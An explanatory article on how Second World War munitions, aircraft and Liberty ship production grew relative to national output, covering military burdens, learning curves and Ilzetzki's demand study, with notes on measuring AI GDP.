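# Wartime industrial mobilization: how fast priority industries grew in the Second World War, and what this implies for AI

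## How one industry can multiply while the whole economy barely grows

Wartime industrial mobilization is the movement of labour, materials and factories from civilian to war use, by state order, contract or both. The largest case on record is the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1944, the United States raised its yearly output of combat munitions (weapons and military equipment, from rifles to warships) from $1.5 billion to $42 billion at 1944 prices. Britain and the Soviet Union each roughly tripled theirs. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints these estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a planner at the US War Production Board.

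No national economy grew nearly that fast. Total American output rose by a little over half in those four years, British output rose by about a quarter from 1939 to its peak in 1943, and Soviet output fell by a third before it began to recover. Forecasters have since used the wartime surges as a benchmark for how fast a country might build robots or AI hardware, so it matters what the industry and whole-economy figures measure and how they are related.

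### GDP, deflators and the military burden

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. It includes only final goods, so the steel in a tank counts once, as part of the tank's price. Older sources use gross national product (GNP), which differs only by income from abroad. Some also subtract the wear on buildings and machines, which gives net national product.

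Price changes make it hard to compare output in different years. If an army's spending on trucks triples while the price of a truck doubles, the army gets only 50% more trucks. The price index used to convert spending into quantity is called a deflator. Here it is 2, and 3 divided by 2 is 1.5. Output valued at the prices of a single year is called output at constant prices, or "real" output.

A deflator has to compare prices for the same product over time, which is difficult when the product changes. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives computers as an example. A machine with the features of a standard 2005 model cost three-quarters less by 2018, so $1,000 spent on computers in 2018 counts as $4,000 at 2005 prices, even though few buyers in 2018 would have wanted the old machine. Weapons output is hard to measure for the same reason. Britain built 2,828 aircraft in 1938 and 26,461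 in 1944, about nine times as many. But the average structure weight more than doubled as heavy bombers came into production, according to Broadberry and Howlett (2014) in *Lessons Learned?*, so total weight rose about 21-fold.

The military burden is military spending as a percentage of national income. It covers soldiers' pay and food as well as munitions. Harrison (2019) explains in the lecture slides *World War II* why historians calculate it in two ways. The burden at current prices measures how far a country was willing to give up other uses of its resources, while the burden at constant prices tracks the changing volumes of military and civilian goods.

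The figures in the table below come from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. GDP is in billions of 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in price levels between countries. The burden is measured at constant prices for the United States and the Soviet Union and at current prices for Britain.

| | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
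| GDP, United States | 800 | 869 | 943 | 1,094 | 1,235 | 1,399 | 1,499 |
| GDP, Britain | 284 | 287 | 316 | 344 | 353 | 361 | 346 |
| GDP, Soviet Union | 359 | 366 | 417 | 359 | 274 | 305 | 362 |
| Military burden, United States | – | 1% | 2% | 11% | 32% | 43% | 45% |
| Military burden, Britain | – | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Military burden, Soviet Union | – | – | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |

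The Soviet GDP row includes Harrison's later corrections for a spreadsheet error that overstated the figures in the printed book. The mixture of price bases in the lower half makes little difference. At current prices the American burden in 1944 was 42% instead of 45%, and Harrison infers that the British figures would hardly change either, since British consumer prices and the general deflator followed nearly the same path.

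American GDP rose by about 59% from 1940 to 1944 and British GDP by about 26% from 1939 to 1943, while Soviet GDP fell by about 34% from 1940 to 1942. The common picture of a war industry growing rapidly inside a slow-growing economy therefore fits Britain, especially after 1941. British GDP had grown quickly by peacetime standards until then, but it rose by only about 0.6% from 1941 to 1944. The picture does not fit the Soviet Union, whose economy collapsed. The American economy grew by some 12% a year on these figures, and the picture fits it only on disputed measures. Even an older official index at 1939 prices shows American output rising by 41%.

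### The arithmetic of shares

The growth of a whole economy is the sum of the growth of its parts, each weighted by its share of output. With two sectors, a fast one that starts with share *s* and grows at rate *g*₁, and the rest, which grows at *g*₂:

total growth = *s* × *g*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *g*₂

Suppose the fast sector makes up 2% of output and grows tenfold (by 900%), while everything else shrinks by 15%. The fast sector adds 0.02 × 900 = 18 percentage points to overall growth, and the rest subtracts 0.98 × 15 = 14.7. GDP therefore grows by 3.3%, which on its own would suggest an unremarkable year.

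A fast-growing sector affects GDP more as it expands, because its share of the economy rises. After the surge, the sector makes up 19% of the larger total. If it then doubles while the rest of the economy stands still, GDP rises by 19%, whereas doubling from the original 2% share would have added only two percentage points. Once an industry is this large, multiplying its output must raise GDP noticeably unless other output shrinks by a similar amount.

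The same calculation, applied to the table, splits each country's change in GDP into a military and a civilian part. In the United States from 1940 to 1944, military spending added about 70% of 1940 GDP and everything else subtracted about 11%, which leaves the 59% growth. As percentages of starting GDP, the figures are roughly plus 54 and minus 28 for Britain from 1939 to 1943, and plus 23 and minus 57 for the Soviet Union from 1940 to 1942. These numbers are rough because a starting share rounded to 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and because part of what the British and Soviet forces used came from abroad, so civilians lost somewhat less than the subtraction implies. *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality* (Mason and Bossie, 2020) uses other data and finds a fairly similar split for the United States: military output up by 80% of prewar GDP by 1944, and civilian output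 down by about 10%.

So three countries with large munitions surges had very different totals, and the difference lies mostly in what happened to everything else.

### Where the resources came from

An economy can use what it produces plus what it imports, less what it exports. Those goods go to household consumption, to investment in houses, plant and equipment, or to the government. A government that wants more weapons therefore has five possible sources for them. It can raise output by using idle workers and plant or by increasing productivity, or it can reduce consumption, reduce investment, or increase net imports.

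**Idle workers and plant.** American unemployment averaged 13.3% between 1929 and 1939, and Tassava counts about 5.3 million people still without work in the summer of 1940. More people were available to work than the unemployment figures showed. Mason and Bossie, in a think-tank paper that argues for large public investment, estimate that the armed forces, war factories and civilian government took on about 13 million more people. About five million of them had been unemployed, and some eight million, many of them women, had not been in the labour force at all. This source of growth runs out once the idle workers and factories are in use. Rockoff (1995) argues in *From Plowshares to Swords* that unemployed resources were important in the defence build-up before the United States entered the war, but relatively unimportant once it was fighting.

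Britain also had slack. Between 1938 and 1943, its total employment rose 16.6% while its working population grew only 6.4%, and much of the difference came from people who had been out of work before the war. The Soviet Union had almost no slack, because its planners had already strained the economy beyond full employment by the late 1930s. Harrison concludes that they could speed up rearmament only by taking resources from civilians, especially from household consumption.

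**Higher productivity.** American GDP grew by nearly 80% from 1939 to 1944 on the series Mason and Bossie use. In a breakdown by Rockoff that they report, more employment supplied about 20 percentage points of that growth, longer hours another 20, workers moving into more productive sectors 10, additional capital 10, and a general rise in productivity the last 20. They call the split very rough, and economists dispute the productivity part. If the split is right, half the growth came from more hours of work and half from more output per hour.

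**Lower consumption.** Consumption fell from 78.8% of British spending in 1938 to 51.9% in 1943, according to Broadberry and Howlett. The share fell by a third, but GDP was 27% higher, so the quantity of goods households consumed fell by about 16%.

**Lower investment** was the main civilian sacrifice in the United States, according to Mason and Bossie, who attribute almost all of the fall in civilian output to investment and non-military government. Fujita, Ramey and Roded also find that military spending crowded out consumer durables, housing and business capital. (Durables are partly consumption and partly investment, so a household that cannot buy a car has lost consumption and also put off an investment.) The fall in private investment overstates the loss to the country's productive capacity, because the government built war plants, some of which later made civilian goods. A country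 can live off its existing houses and machines for a few years, but eventually they need repair or replacement.

**Foreign supply.** Net imports reached 17% of British national income in 1940 and 18% of Soviet national income in 1943, according to Harrison's 1988 article. The US figure was minus 6% in 1943 because the United States was supplying its allies, chiefly through Lend-Lease, the programme that from 1941 sent them goods without immediate payment. Broadberry and Harrison, in *The Economics of the Second World War*, summarize the historian David Edgerton's argument that Britain mobilized so far and so fast partly because it could import while exporting very little.

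These transfers also distort measures of the military burden, because the United States counted a Lend-Lease tank as its own military spending and the country that received the tank counted it again. Harrison therefore calculated the burden in two ways, by the resources each country's war effort used and by the resources each country supplied from its own production. Both are shares of net national product, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table. In 1943 the British war effort used resources worth 57% of net national product, against 47% for the American. By the second measure, the American burden was larger, at 53% against 47% for Britain.

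Growth in output covered about two-thirds of the increase in American war spending and just over half of the British increase. Soviet output fell between 1940 and 1942, so the entire increase in Soviet war spending had to come out of civilian use or from abroad.

### The Baumol effect and falling prices

In peacetime, a fast-growing sector often fails to speed up growth in the rest of the economy because of what economists call the Baumol effect. Sectors whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive and often take a growing share of spending. Suppose a chip-maker and a barber earn the same wage because either could change jobs. If the chip-maker learns to make twice as many chips an hour, each chip takes half as much labour, so a haircut that used to buy one chip now buys two, even though the barber is no more productive. *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease* points out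 that such price changes even out productivity across sectors when economists measure it in money.

If buyers want only a few more chips at the lower price, spending drifts towards haircuts, and the fast sector's weight in the growth formula shrinks. Coey (2025) works through the extreme case with software and housing, where housing productivity does not grow. All labour gradually moves into housing, and software's share of spending and the economy's growth rate both tend to zero, however fast programmers improve. Coey stresses that this outcome depends on preferences and that all labour could equally flow into software. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, reach a compatible result for 65 American industries. Uneven gains from AI could produce a Baumol effect, but it stays small if buyers readily switch towards what has become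 cheap, or if workers and capital can move freely between sectors.

In wartime, demand does not limit an industry's growth in the usual way. Governments ordered more aircraft as aircraft got cheaper, which is why the military share in the table climbs so steeply. Any comparison between wartime munitions and a modern industry therefore has to account for who would keep buying the modern industry's output.

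Falling prices can also hide real growth. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which the fast-growing sector makes 2. That sector's output rises tenfold, its price falls by 90%, and the rest of the economy stays the same. Buyers still spend 2 on its products, so its share of the economy at current prices is unchanged. At the old prices, the sector's output is now worth 20 and the economy has grown by 18%. At the new prices, its original output was worth only 0.2 and the economy has grown by 1.8%. Both figures are correct, and the American statistical office combines them in a chained Fisher index, which takes their geometric mean (here about 9.6%) for each pair of neighbouring years and links the results. Measures of the war economies that use a single year's prices do no such averaging. In the Soviet case, where weapons became cheaper and food dearer, the choice of prices considerably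 changes the measured military burden.

The AI industry is a current example. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate an American "AI GDP" by treating AI computation as an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells its services back. In current dollars, the island's GDP grew by about 145% in 2025, to $251 billion. Adjusted for quality, it grew by more than 2,600%, because their deflator assumes that the price of AI output at a fixed level of test performance falls by 94% a year. They compare this with semiconductors, whose share of GDP stayed modest for decades while the performance of each generation of chips soared.

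Two years of growth at the adjusted rate put the AI GDP of 2025 at $31 trillion in 2023 prices, roughly the size of the entire American economy, but nobody would have paid 2023 prices for that much output. Korinek and McKelvey call the link between test scores and economic value uncertain. They estimate that the unmeasured improvement could have added at most two percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025, and only if every gain in quality had passed fully into final goods.

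## American aircraft, 1940 to 1944

Aircraft were the largest item in the American military budget, and making them became the country's largest industry during the war. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, puts peak spending on aircraft at about 10% of pre-war GDP. All American defence took a similar share of GDP at the height of the Vietnam War. The industry grew from a very small base. American factories produced only 1,800 military planes in 1938, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Expands*.

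### Foreign orders and the call for 50,000 planes

The expansion began with foreign orders. On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that American capacity for building warplanes had more than doubled over the previous year, from about 6,000 planes a year, mostly because of orders from abroad. In the same message, which the online library ibiblio reproduces, he asked Congress not to hamper deliveries to foreign buyers.

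The claim about capacity was somewhat overstated. T. P. Wright, a vice-president of the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright and a government adviser, put capacity on 1 July 1940 at about 10,200 planes a year, according to a press summary in the National Library of New Zealand. The industry then had 10 million square feet of floor space for aircraft and 4.5 million more for engines and propellers. Even so, foreign orders had given the United States a working industry to expand before its own large orders arrived.

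Roosevelt wanted the country to be able to build "at least 50,000 planes a year", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *FDR's Fifty Thousand Airplanes*. He separately called for a programme to provide 50,000 planes. The first figure was a rate of production, and he set no deadline for reaching it. Later accounts often change the meaning. Ilzetzki describes the goal as 50,000 planes during the whole war, while a history of a Ford bomber plant in the trade magazine Assembly says Roosevelt demanded them within 12 months.

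American factories built about 100,000 aircraft in 1944 alone, so 50,000 would have been a modest goal for the whole war. It would have been a hopeless goal for 12 months. The Evening Post's *American Planes* (1940) reports that in August 1940 the National Defence Commission put production at 10,000 a year and expected it to reach 36,000 a year only by December 1941. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets doubted that the country had the capacity to build 50,000 a year, even with no deadline for reaching that rate.

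Aircraft procurement rose during 1940 and 1941, with much of the early output going to the British Empire, but it grew rapidly only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By Harrison's count, American output of combat aircraft tripled from 24,900 in 1942 to 74,100 in 1944, growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The total for 1944 of around 100,000 aircraft includes trainers and other non-combat types.

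### Government factories and cost-plus contracts

Before the war, government orders had been too erratic for aircraft firms to risk building large factories. A firm that expanded to meet wartime demand would also have a mostly idle plant once the war ended. The government therefore paid for much of the expansion. By January 1945, the average airframe plant had received about $15 million in public finance, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), the journal version of the same study. Much of the money came through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that owned factories and leased them to manufacturers.

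Most aircraft contracts were "cost plus fixed fee". The government repaid a firm's audited costs and added an agreed sum for each plane delivered. This protected firms from losses on aircraft whose costs nobody could yet predict, but it removed most of the reward for building them more cheaply.

Limits on profit further weakened the incentive to cut costs. By the end of the war, the law limited the markup to 4% of costs. If a firm at the limit had cut the cost of a bomber from $100,000 to $80,000, its profit would have fallen from $4,000 to $3,200. Ilzetzki concludes that these contracts are unlikely to explain the industry's productivity gains, and that the fixed-price contracts now usual in American procurement give firms a stronger reason to economize.

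The government had an advantage over ordinary customers because it could dictate how many aircraft it wanted. In peacetime, a firm with market power may hold back output, since selling more lowers the price of what it already sells. Price controls played little part, because aircraft firms and their suppliers were exempt from them, but aircraft prices still fell steeply.

### From job shop to production line

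In 1940 an aircraft factory was still a job shop, where skilled workers made and fitted parts for each order. Charles Sorensen, a Ford executive who visited the Consolidated Aircraft plant in San Diego, compared the work to tailoring a suit. Car makers had used mass production for decades, but aircraft managers insisted that it would not work for a machine with hundreds of thousands of parts. Peacetime orders were also too small to repay the expensive preparation that line production needed.

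Wartime orders led engineers to divide each aircraft into sections that separate crews could build at the same time. At North American's Kansas City plant, for example, they split the B-25 bomber into the front, centre and rear fuselage, the wings and the tail, and divided each of these into smaller assemblies. Factories arranged machines in the order of the work, so parts moved steadily forward instead of back and forth across the floor. Clerks had to schedule thousands of parts, and planners had to match the pace of each feeder line to that of final assembly.

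Much of the improvement was organizational, as at Boeing's Seattle plant, which built the B-17 bomber. Managers replaced the central store of finished parts with small bins near the work, which held eight to ten days' supply. They divided the assembly area into many small sections, so more people could work on one aircraft without getting in each other's way. Output per hour rose by 240% between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war.

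The workforce became less skilled over the same period, according to a study by the economist Kazuhiro Mishina that Ilzetzki summarizes. Many of the original craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors, and their replacements often had only a year or two of factory experience. Better procedures and clearer drawings made up for the lost skill. At its Santa Monica plant, Douglas introduced three-dimensional cutaway drawings that workers could follow without much training.

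**Standard models.** Before the war, aircraft makers built to each customer's detailed specifications. To allow longer production runs, the Army Air Force and the War Production Board, which coordinated the war economy, agreed to buy standard models. Separate modification centres then adapted the finished aircraft for particular uses and repaired production faults. This let the armed forces change aircraft in response to combat experience without stopping the main production line each time.

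Factories could have looked more efficient than they were if they left more work for the modification centres. Ilzetzki tests this using the few centres that each served a single plant. Employment at the centre rose almost in step with hours worked at the plant, but was essentially unrelated to the plant's productivity growth. This is some evidence that factories did not raise their measured productivity by shifting work to the centres, but no general quality records survive to settle the question. In 1943 a Senate committee confirmed that a Curtiss-Wright subsidiary had delivered defective engines.

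**Subcontracting.** Once parts were interchangeable, aircraft firms could have wingtips and other components made elsewhere, in feeder plants. At the median aircraft plant, the share of hours worked in feeder plants rose from 10% to 30%. Boeing opened its own in the summer of 1943 to reach workers outside the crowded Seattle area. Subcontracting brought in more labour but was difficult to supervise, especially when designs changed. After the war, many executives told Harvard researchers that it had been more trouble than it was worth.

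Some factories changed more than others. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for new mass-production techniques and found them at nearly half of the aircraft plants by the end of the war. The true share may be higher, since some changes would have gone unreported.

The industry also grew by using far more labour and space. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, hours worked and factory floor space each grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft produced grew about 3.5-fold. That is about 40% more aircraft for the same labour and space (Ilzetzki's figure is 35%), so most of the growth in numbers came from added labour and space. But aircraft were also getting heavier. Measured by weight, productivity rose by roughly 250% and contributed at least as much to growth as the added labour and space did.

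Longer factory hours can explain only part of these gains. At the end of 1942, the median plant used 52% of its round-the-clock capacity, compared with about 35% in normal times, and its workers averaged nearly 50 hours a week. Both figures then fell as productivity rose. By one estimate, productivity fell across American manufacturing as a whole, which would make the aircraft industry's productivity gains unusual.

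### Willow Run and the delay before volume output

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan was the best-known attempt to mass-produce bombers using the methods of the car industry. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941, but the first complete B-24 bombers did not leave the plant until the autumn of 1942. Output approached the planned rate of one bomber an hour in 1944, about three years after construction began.

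Once it had a building, Ford still had to design and make thousands of specialized tools. Much of this tooling suited long runs of an unchanging aircraft, but the air force kept revising the B-24. The plant was also far from most available housing, and Ford struggled to keep workers there. The quit rate peaked at 50% a month, according to a history by Maury Klein that Ilzetzki cites, compared with an average of about 4% across aircraft plants.

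Other plants had delays too. Bell's B-29 programme in Marietta, Georgia, dated from December 1941, and the factory began large-scale production in early 1944. Across the industry, Ilzetzki finds that spending on buildings best predicts the floor space in use nine months later. That lag excludes the time still needed to install tools, train workers and increase output.

The aircraft that reached the front in 1944 therefore depended partly on decisions made in 1941 or earlier. Existing plants could raise output faster than new ones, which helps explain why they received many of the first orders and ran closest to capacity early in the war.

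### Wright's learning curve

T. P. Wright, who surveyed the industry's capacity in 1940, had described in 1936 how aircraft became cheaper as a factory built more of them. The relationship, now known as Wright's learning curve, is:

unit cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

Here *a* is the cost of the first aircraft, cumulative output is the total number built so far, and *b* determines how quickly cost falls. Under the formula, cost keeps falling even at a plant with steady monthly output, because its cumulative output is still growing. The formula can also describe hours of labour per aircraft.

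Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour and *b* is 0.32. Each doubling of cumulative output then reduces the hours needed by about 20%:

| Aircraft | Hours of labour |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 80,000 |
| 100th | 23,000 |
| 1,000th | 11,000 |
| 2,000th | 8,800 |

Each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cuts the hours per plane by the same percentage, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The second aircraft takes 20,000 fewer hours than the first, while the 2,000th takes only 2,200 fewer than the 1,000th.

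Frozen designs were valuable partly because switching to a new model can cost a factory some of the efficiency it has gained through experience. Benkard (1999) finds in *Learning and Forgetting* that only some of a firm's experience carries over to the next generation of an aircraft, and that experience fades if the firm does not keep producing. At the 5% monthly rate of forgetting that Ilzetzki takes from Benkard's work, a little over half of a plant's experience would remain after a year without production.

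A conventional regression on the wartime aircraft data gives a *b* of about 0.33, close to the value in the example and to estimates for other wartime products. This does not establish that ordering more planes made them cheaper by a predictable amount, because the same pattern would appear if the government sent more orders to factories that were already efficient. Those factories would build the most planes and have the lowest costs even if nobody learned anything from the extra production.

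Ilzetzki finds signs of this. Production lines that were more productive in January 1944 went on to accumulate more output by May 1945, and lines with more experience had already been more productive during the previous year. When the regression includes current output and productivity over the preceding six months, the coefficient on cumulative output falls from 0.28 to 0.01. The conventional curve therefore cannot show how much of the improvement the orders caused. Learning may still have contributed, because past productivity already reflects what a factory had learned by then.

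Chodorow-Reich's *Discussion* (2021), a comment on an early version of the study, describes the wider problem of working out why productivity and output rise together. Higher productivity can cause a boom, but a boom can also raise productivity, as can experience. Factories also use their machines more intensively when demand is high, which can look like better technology.

### Ilzetzki's test of cause and effect

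To separate these effects, Ilzetzki needed changes in orders that were unrelated to how efficient a particular factory was. He uses monthly reports to the Army Air Force from 61 plants making 83 aircraft models. The reports cover 204 combinations of plant and model, which he calls production lines, but he leaves out those that made few aircraft or ran only briefly.

The reports give the hours of direct labour, including subcontractors' work, that went into the last plane each line delivered each month. Ilzetzki uses these hours to calculate labour productivity (aircraft per hour worked). The study also estimates total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. It measures capital by the factory floor space in use, adjusted for the number of shifts. It measures output in physical aircraft, so changes in prices or profits cannot distort the result.

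The method relies on the difference between choosing a type of aircraft and choosing who should build it. Military planners decided how many bombers or fighters they needed largely on strategic grounds, but procurement officers were likely to favour factories that could deliver. Total orders for a type of aircraft can therefore be used to estimate the effect of demand, whereas orders to a particular factory also reflect its productivity.

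In August 1943, the United States lost 60 of 376 bombers in an attack on Schweinfurt, Germany, which was beyond the range of escort fighters. The loss strengthened the case for building more fighters, so a fighter plant would receive more orders whether or not it had become more efficient.

Ilzetzki sorts aircraft into six broad types: bombers, fighters, transports, trainers, communications aircraft and other specialized aircraft. For each production line in each month, the study uses the total output of the same type at all *other* plants to predict the demand the line would face. Economists call such a predictor an instrument. The study then measures how productivity changed over the following months in response to the predicted part of demand alone.

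The comparison also controls for lasting differences between production lines, such as a bomber taking more hours to build than a trainer, and for changes that affected every line in the same month, such as industry-wide improvement during the war. It therefore tests whether lines that received an extra increase in demand improved faster than others.

In the 2023 working paper, each additional 1% of demand raised labour productivity by 0.33% and TFP by 0.375% within 12 months. The journal version, *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), also finds that demand raised productivity, but its estimates are higher, at about 0.51% and 0.50%. Ilzetzki's 2021 slides of the same title had put the TFP gain at 0.2%, so the TFP estimate has more than doubled since then. The published estimate for labour productivity also has a wide margin of error, from about 0.25% to 0.76%.

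If the published TFP estimate held for a change as large as a doubling of output, demand that doubled a factory's output would raise its productivity by about 41%. The factory would still need about 41% more labour and capital, since 1.41 × 1.41 is roughly 2. With the 2023 estimate, productivity would rise by 30% and the factory would need 54% more labour and capital.

Productivity gains were larger at plants that were already using more of their capacity. Ilzetzki divides plants at the median of capacity use early in the war. In the working paper, the same increase in demand raised labour productivity about 60% more and TFP 100% more at the busier plants than at the others. In the published version, both gains are about 84% larger at the busier plants. Even the less busy plants were running more intensively than was normal in peacetime.

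Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A factory with spare capacity can meet a new order by adding a shift, but one that already runs long shifts must pay overtime, typically at a 50% premium, and strain its equipment. The busy factory therefore saves more by adopting a better production method, even if the change is expensive. Consistent with this, factories that had built more aircraft later adopted more mass-production techniques, but only if they had started the war close to capacity. The busier plants also turned to subcontractors more when demand rose.

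The result depends heavily on the instrument. An ordinary regression with the same data finds almost no gain in productivity a year after an increase in demand. Ilzetzki suggests that officials may have steered some orders towards less productive plants in areas with spare workers, which would hide the benefit. The criticism of the older learning curves relies on the opposite assumption, that orders went to the more productive plants. Both could have happened, but then the result depends on how well the instrument separates the two effects.

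The instrument would be invalid if, for example, new methods spread through all bomber plants and raised their output and productivity together. Ilzetzki tests for this by controlling for productivity growth at other plants making the same type of aircraft, and still finds a positive effect. The evidence on busy plants is less secure because they were older on average, and the instrument predicts demand only weakly once the published analysis allows plants of different ages to respond differently.

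Comparing production lines also cannot show how much of the industry's total productivity growth came from government orders. If one plant copied improvements from another, both would gain, and the comparison would miss part of the benefit. It would also miss any loss that affected all plants, such as a general shortage of experienced managers.

The study also cannot clearly separate experience from scale. A factory that builds more this month also has a larger cumulative total, so the two rise together. The distinction matters because a benefit from high current output could disappear when orders fall, whereas knowledge might last. The detailed monthly reports ended with the war, so the evidence about what lasted is only indirect. Among plants that had started the war close to capacity, those with 10% more wartime output had about 1.3% more growth in patents over the following decade, relative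 to less busy plants.

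## American cargo ships

American shipyards offer a better test than aircraft plants of how much manufacturers learned from repeating the same work, because aircraft designs changed frequently while the shipyards repeatedly built one cargo ship design, the Liberty ship. Seventeen yards delivered 2,718 Liberty ships between December 1941 and October 1945, according to the Naval Marine Archive's *EC2 General Cargo Ships (Liberty Ships)*.

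### One design, new yards and prefabricated hulls

As with aircraft, British orders came first. Time magazine reported that the Todd yard at Richmond, California, delivered its first ship for Britain ten months after signing the contract. The US Maritime Commission, the federal agency that bought merchant ships, ordered 312 Liberty ships from nine yards between March and May 1941. *Relative Efficiency of Ship Yards Building Liberty Ships*, a wartime comparison of the builders, says the Commission chose the design because it could be standardized and was fairly easy to build. The ship was 441 feet long, had a steam reciprocating engine and a speed of about 10.5 knots, and carried only essential equipment.

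Existing yards could not build this many ships, so Todd Shipyards and a group led by the industrialist Henry Kaiser created new yards. Established shipbuilders managed seven of the 17 Liberty yards and Kaiser managed six. Local businesses that had never built a ship ran the other four, and their productivity was the lowest. Employment in all American shipyards, including naval ones, grew from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943. On the Pacific coast, it grew 32-fold between January 1940 and July 1943.

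The main bottleneck was the slipway, the sloping berth where workers assembled a hull. A yard could start the next ship on a slipway only after launching the last one. Builders therefore made large sections, including bow units, stern frames, parts of the deckhouse and the double bottom, elsewhere in the yard and lifted them into place. The best-equipped yards had cranes that could lift 80 tons, compared with the usual 20, and could finish a whole deckhouse before they laid the keel.

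Welding also saved labour, because to rivet a hull, workers had to punch, drill and ream thousands of holes and line up the plates precisely. Most Liberty ships were all-welded, although some yards combined welding with riveting. Each hull took 3,425 tons of steel, and the shipyards competed with other war industries for it.

The naval history site Naval Gazing (2021) reports that average time on the slipway fell by 80% between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth. Kaiser's Oregon yard sustained a slipway time of 17 days in mid-1943. A yard in Richmond launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel, but this was a propaganda exercise that used exceptional amounts of labour and equipment.

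### Deliveries, labour hours and building time

American yards delivered 8.1 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 1942, 19.3 million in 1943 and 16.4 million in 1944, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (May 1945). Deadweight tons measure how much a ship can carry. Deliveries grew by a factor of 2.4 in 1943 and fell by 15% in 1944.

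The fall is partly due to the unit of measurement. More than a fifth of the 1944 tonnage was military types, which carry little cargo for their size. The yards delivered slightly more in 1944 than in 1943 when measured by the weight of the ships themselves.

Liberty ships made up about 62% of the merchant tonnage of those three years. Yards delivered about 1,780 of them by the end of 1943 and another 720 in 1944, as some builders moved on to other types.

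The Bureau also calculated the labour hours and building time for 2,404 Liberty ships delivered by the end of October 1944. The table shows averages for the nine yards that each built at least 100 of these ships, and for the four of those yards that went on to build 300.

| A yard's Liberty ships, in order of delivery | Yards | Labour hours per ship | Days from keel laying to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
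| 1st to 10th | 9 | 1,067,000 | 205 |
| 41st to 50th | 9 | 663,000 | 59 |
| 91st to 100th | 9 | 540,000 | 51 |
| 191st to 200th | 4 | 396,000 | 32 |
| 291st to 300th | 4 | 384,000 | 36 |

The four most prolific yards needed about 1,043,000 hours per ship for their first ten ships, and the hours per ship fell by 63% over 300 ships. That is a drop of roughly 16% for each doubling of a yard's cumulative output, a little slower than the 20% in the aircraft example. The slight rise in building time at the end probably reflects the change to other types of ship.

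Building time fell much faster than labour hours at first. Over a yard's first 50 ships, the days per ship fell by about 71% and the labour hours by only 38%. Yards were putting more labour into each ship per day, and they were also doing more of the work before the keel was laid, which is when the count of days began. Work on a deckhouse finished before then adds to the labour hours but not to the days, so labour hours are the better guide to efficiency.

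The hours needed per ship varied widely between yards. One yard built 351 ships at an average of 413,000 hours each, while another needed 2.26 million hours for each of its 11 ships and then changed to a different type. Every yard that stayed in the programme improved considerably, but some improved much more than others. At the four largest producers, the thirtieth group of ten ships took between 27% and 47% of the hours needed for the first ten.

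### How much the shipbuilders learned

Early researchers attributed much of the improvement to experience (reviewed in Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*). In 1945 A. D. Searle found that the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship within the same yard, which suggests that management mattered. In 1965 Leonard Rapping estimated an equation relating the Liberty yards' output to labour, capital and experience, and concluded that most of the fall in labour hours came from what workers and organizations learned by building ships.

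That conclusion depends on measuring capital properly. If a yard installs bigger cranes while it builds its first 100 ships, its equipment and its experience grow together. An economist who leaves out the cranes will attribute the labour they save to experience. The Bureau considered experience among the most important reasons for the differences between yards, but its explanation also included equipment. The yards with the lowest hours also had spacious sites, more powerful cranes and all-welded construction.

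Thompson (2001), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records of investment and ship quality from the National Archives to re-estimate the rate of learning. The estimate was sensitive to the new capital data. Lafond and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the paper, that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital. Thompson's 1997 draft, which focused on the large Calship yard in Los Angeles, went further and found that learning explained almost none of the productivity gain.

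The distinction matters for cost because shipyards still have to pay for a crane that saves labour. An article in the trade magazine Maritime Reporter (2014) credits changes in method with cutting labour hours by a third, but the cost of a ship fell only about 15%, from $2 million to just under $1.7 million. Labour hours alone can therefore make a programme's costs seem to fall much faster than they do.

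Whatever the yards learned seems to have lasted. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) finds that they forgot much more slowly than earlier estimates suggested, and may not have forgotten anything. The aircraft estimates in the previous section used a loss of 5% a month. The difference may be partly because much of a shipyard's improvement lay in its layout and equipment, which stayed when workers left.

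Experience also carried over to a similar design. In 1944 some yards began building the Victory ship, a faster freighter of about the same size. The first 16 of one cargo version averaged 668,000 hours each, about half of what a yard's first ten Liberty ships had taken but still far more than the 384,000 hours the most experienced yards had reached with the Liberty. A troop-carrying version took more than 1.5 million hours, partly because it needed facilities for the troops.

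### Hull fractures

Thompson found that yards achieved part of the apparent rise in output per worker by building worse ships, measuring quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Welding made fractures more dangerous because a welded hull is effectively one piece of steel and a crack can run through it, while a crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate.

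The Bureau cites a House subcommittee that counted five Liberty ships lost to structural failure, about 0.2% of the fleet. The subcommittee considered some of the failures beyond the yards' control, such as those on ships that had sailed in extremely cold water.

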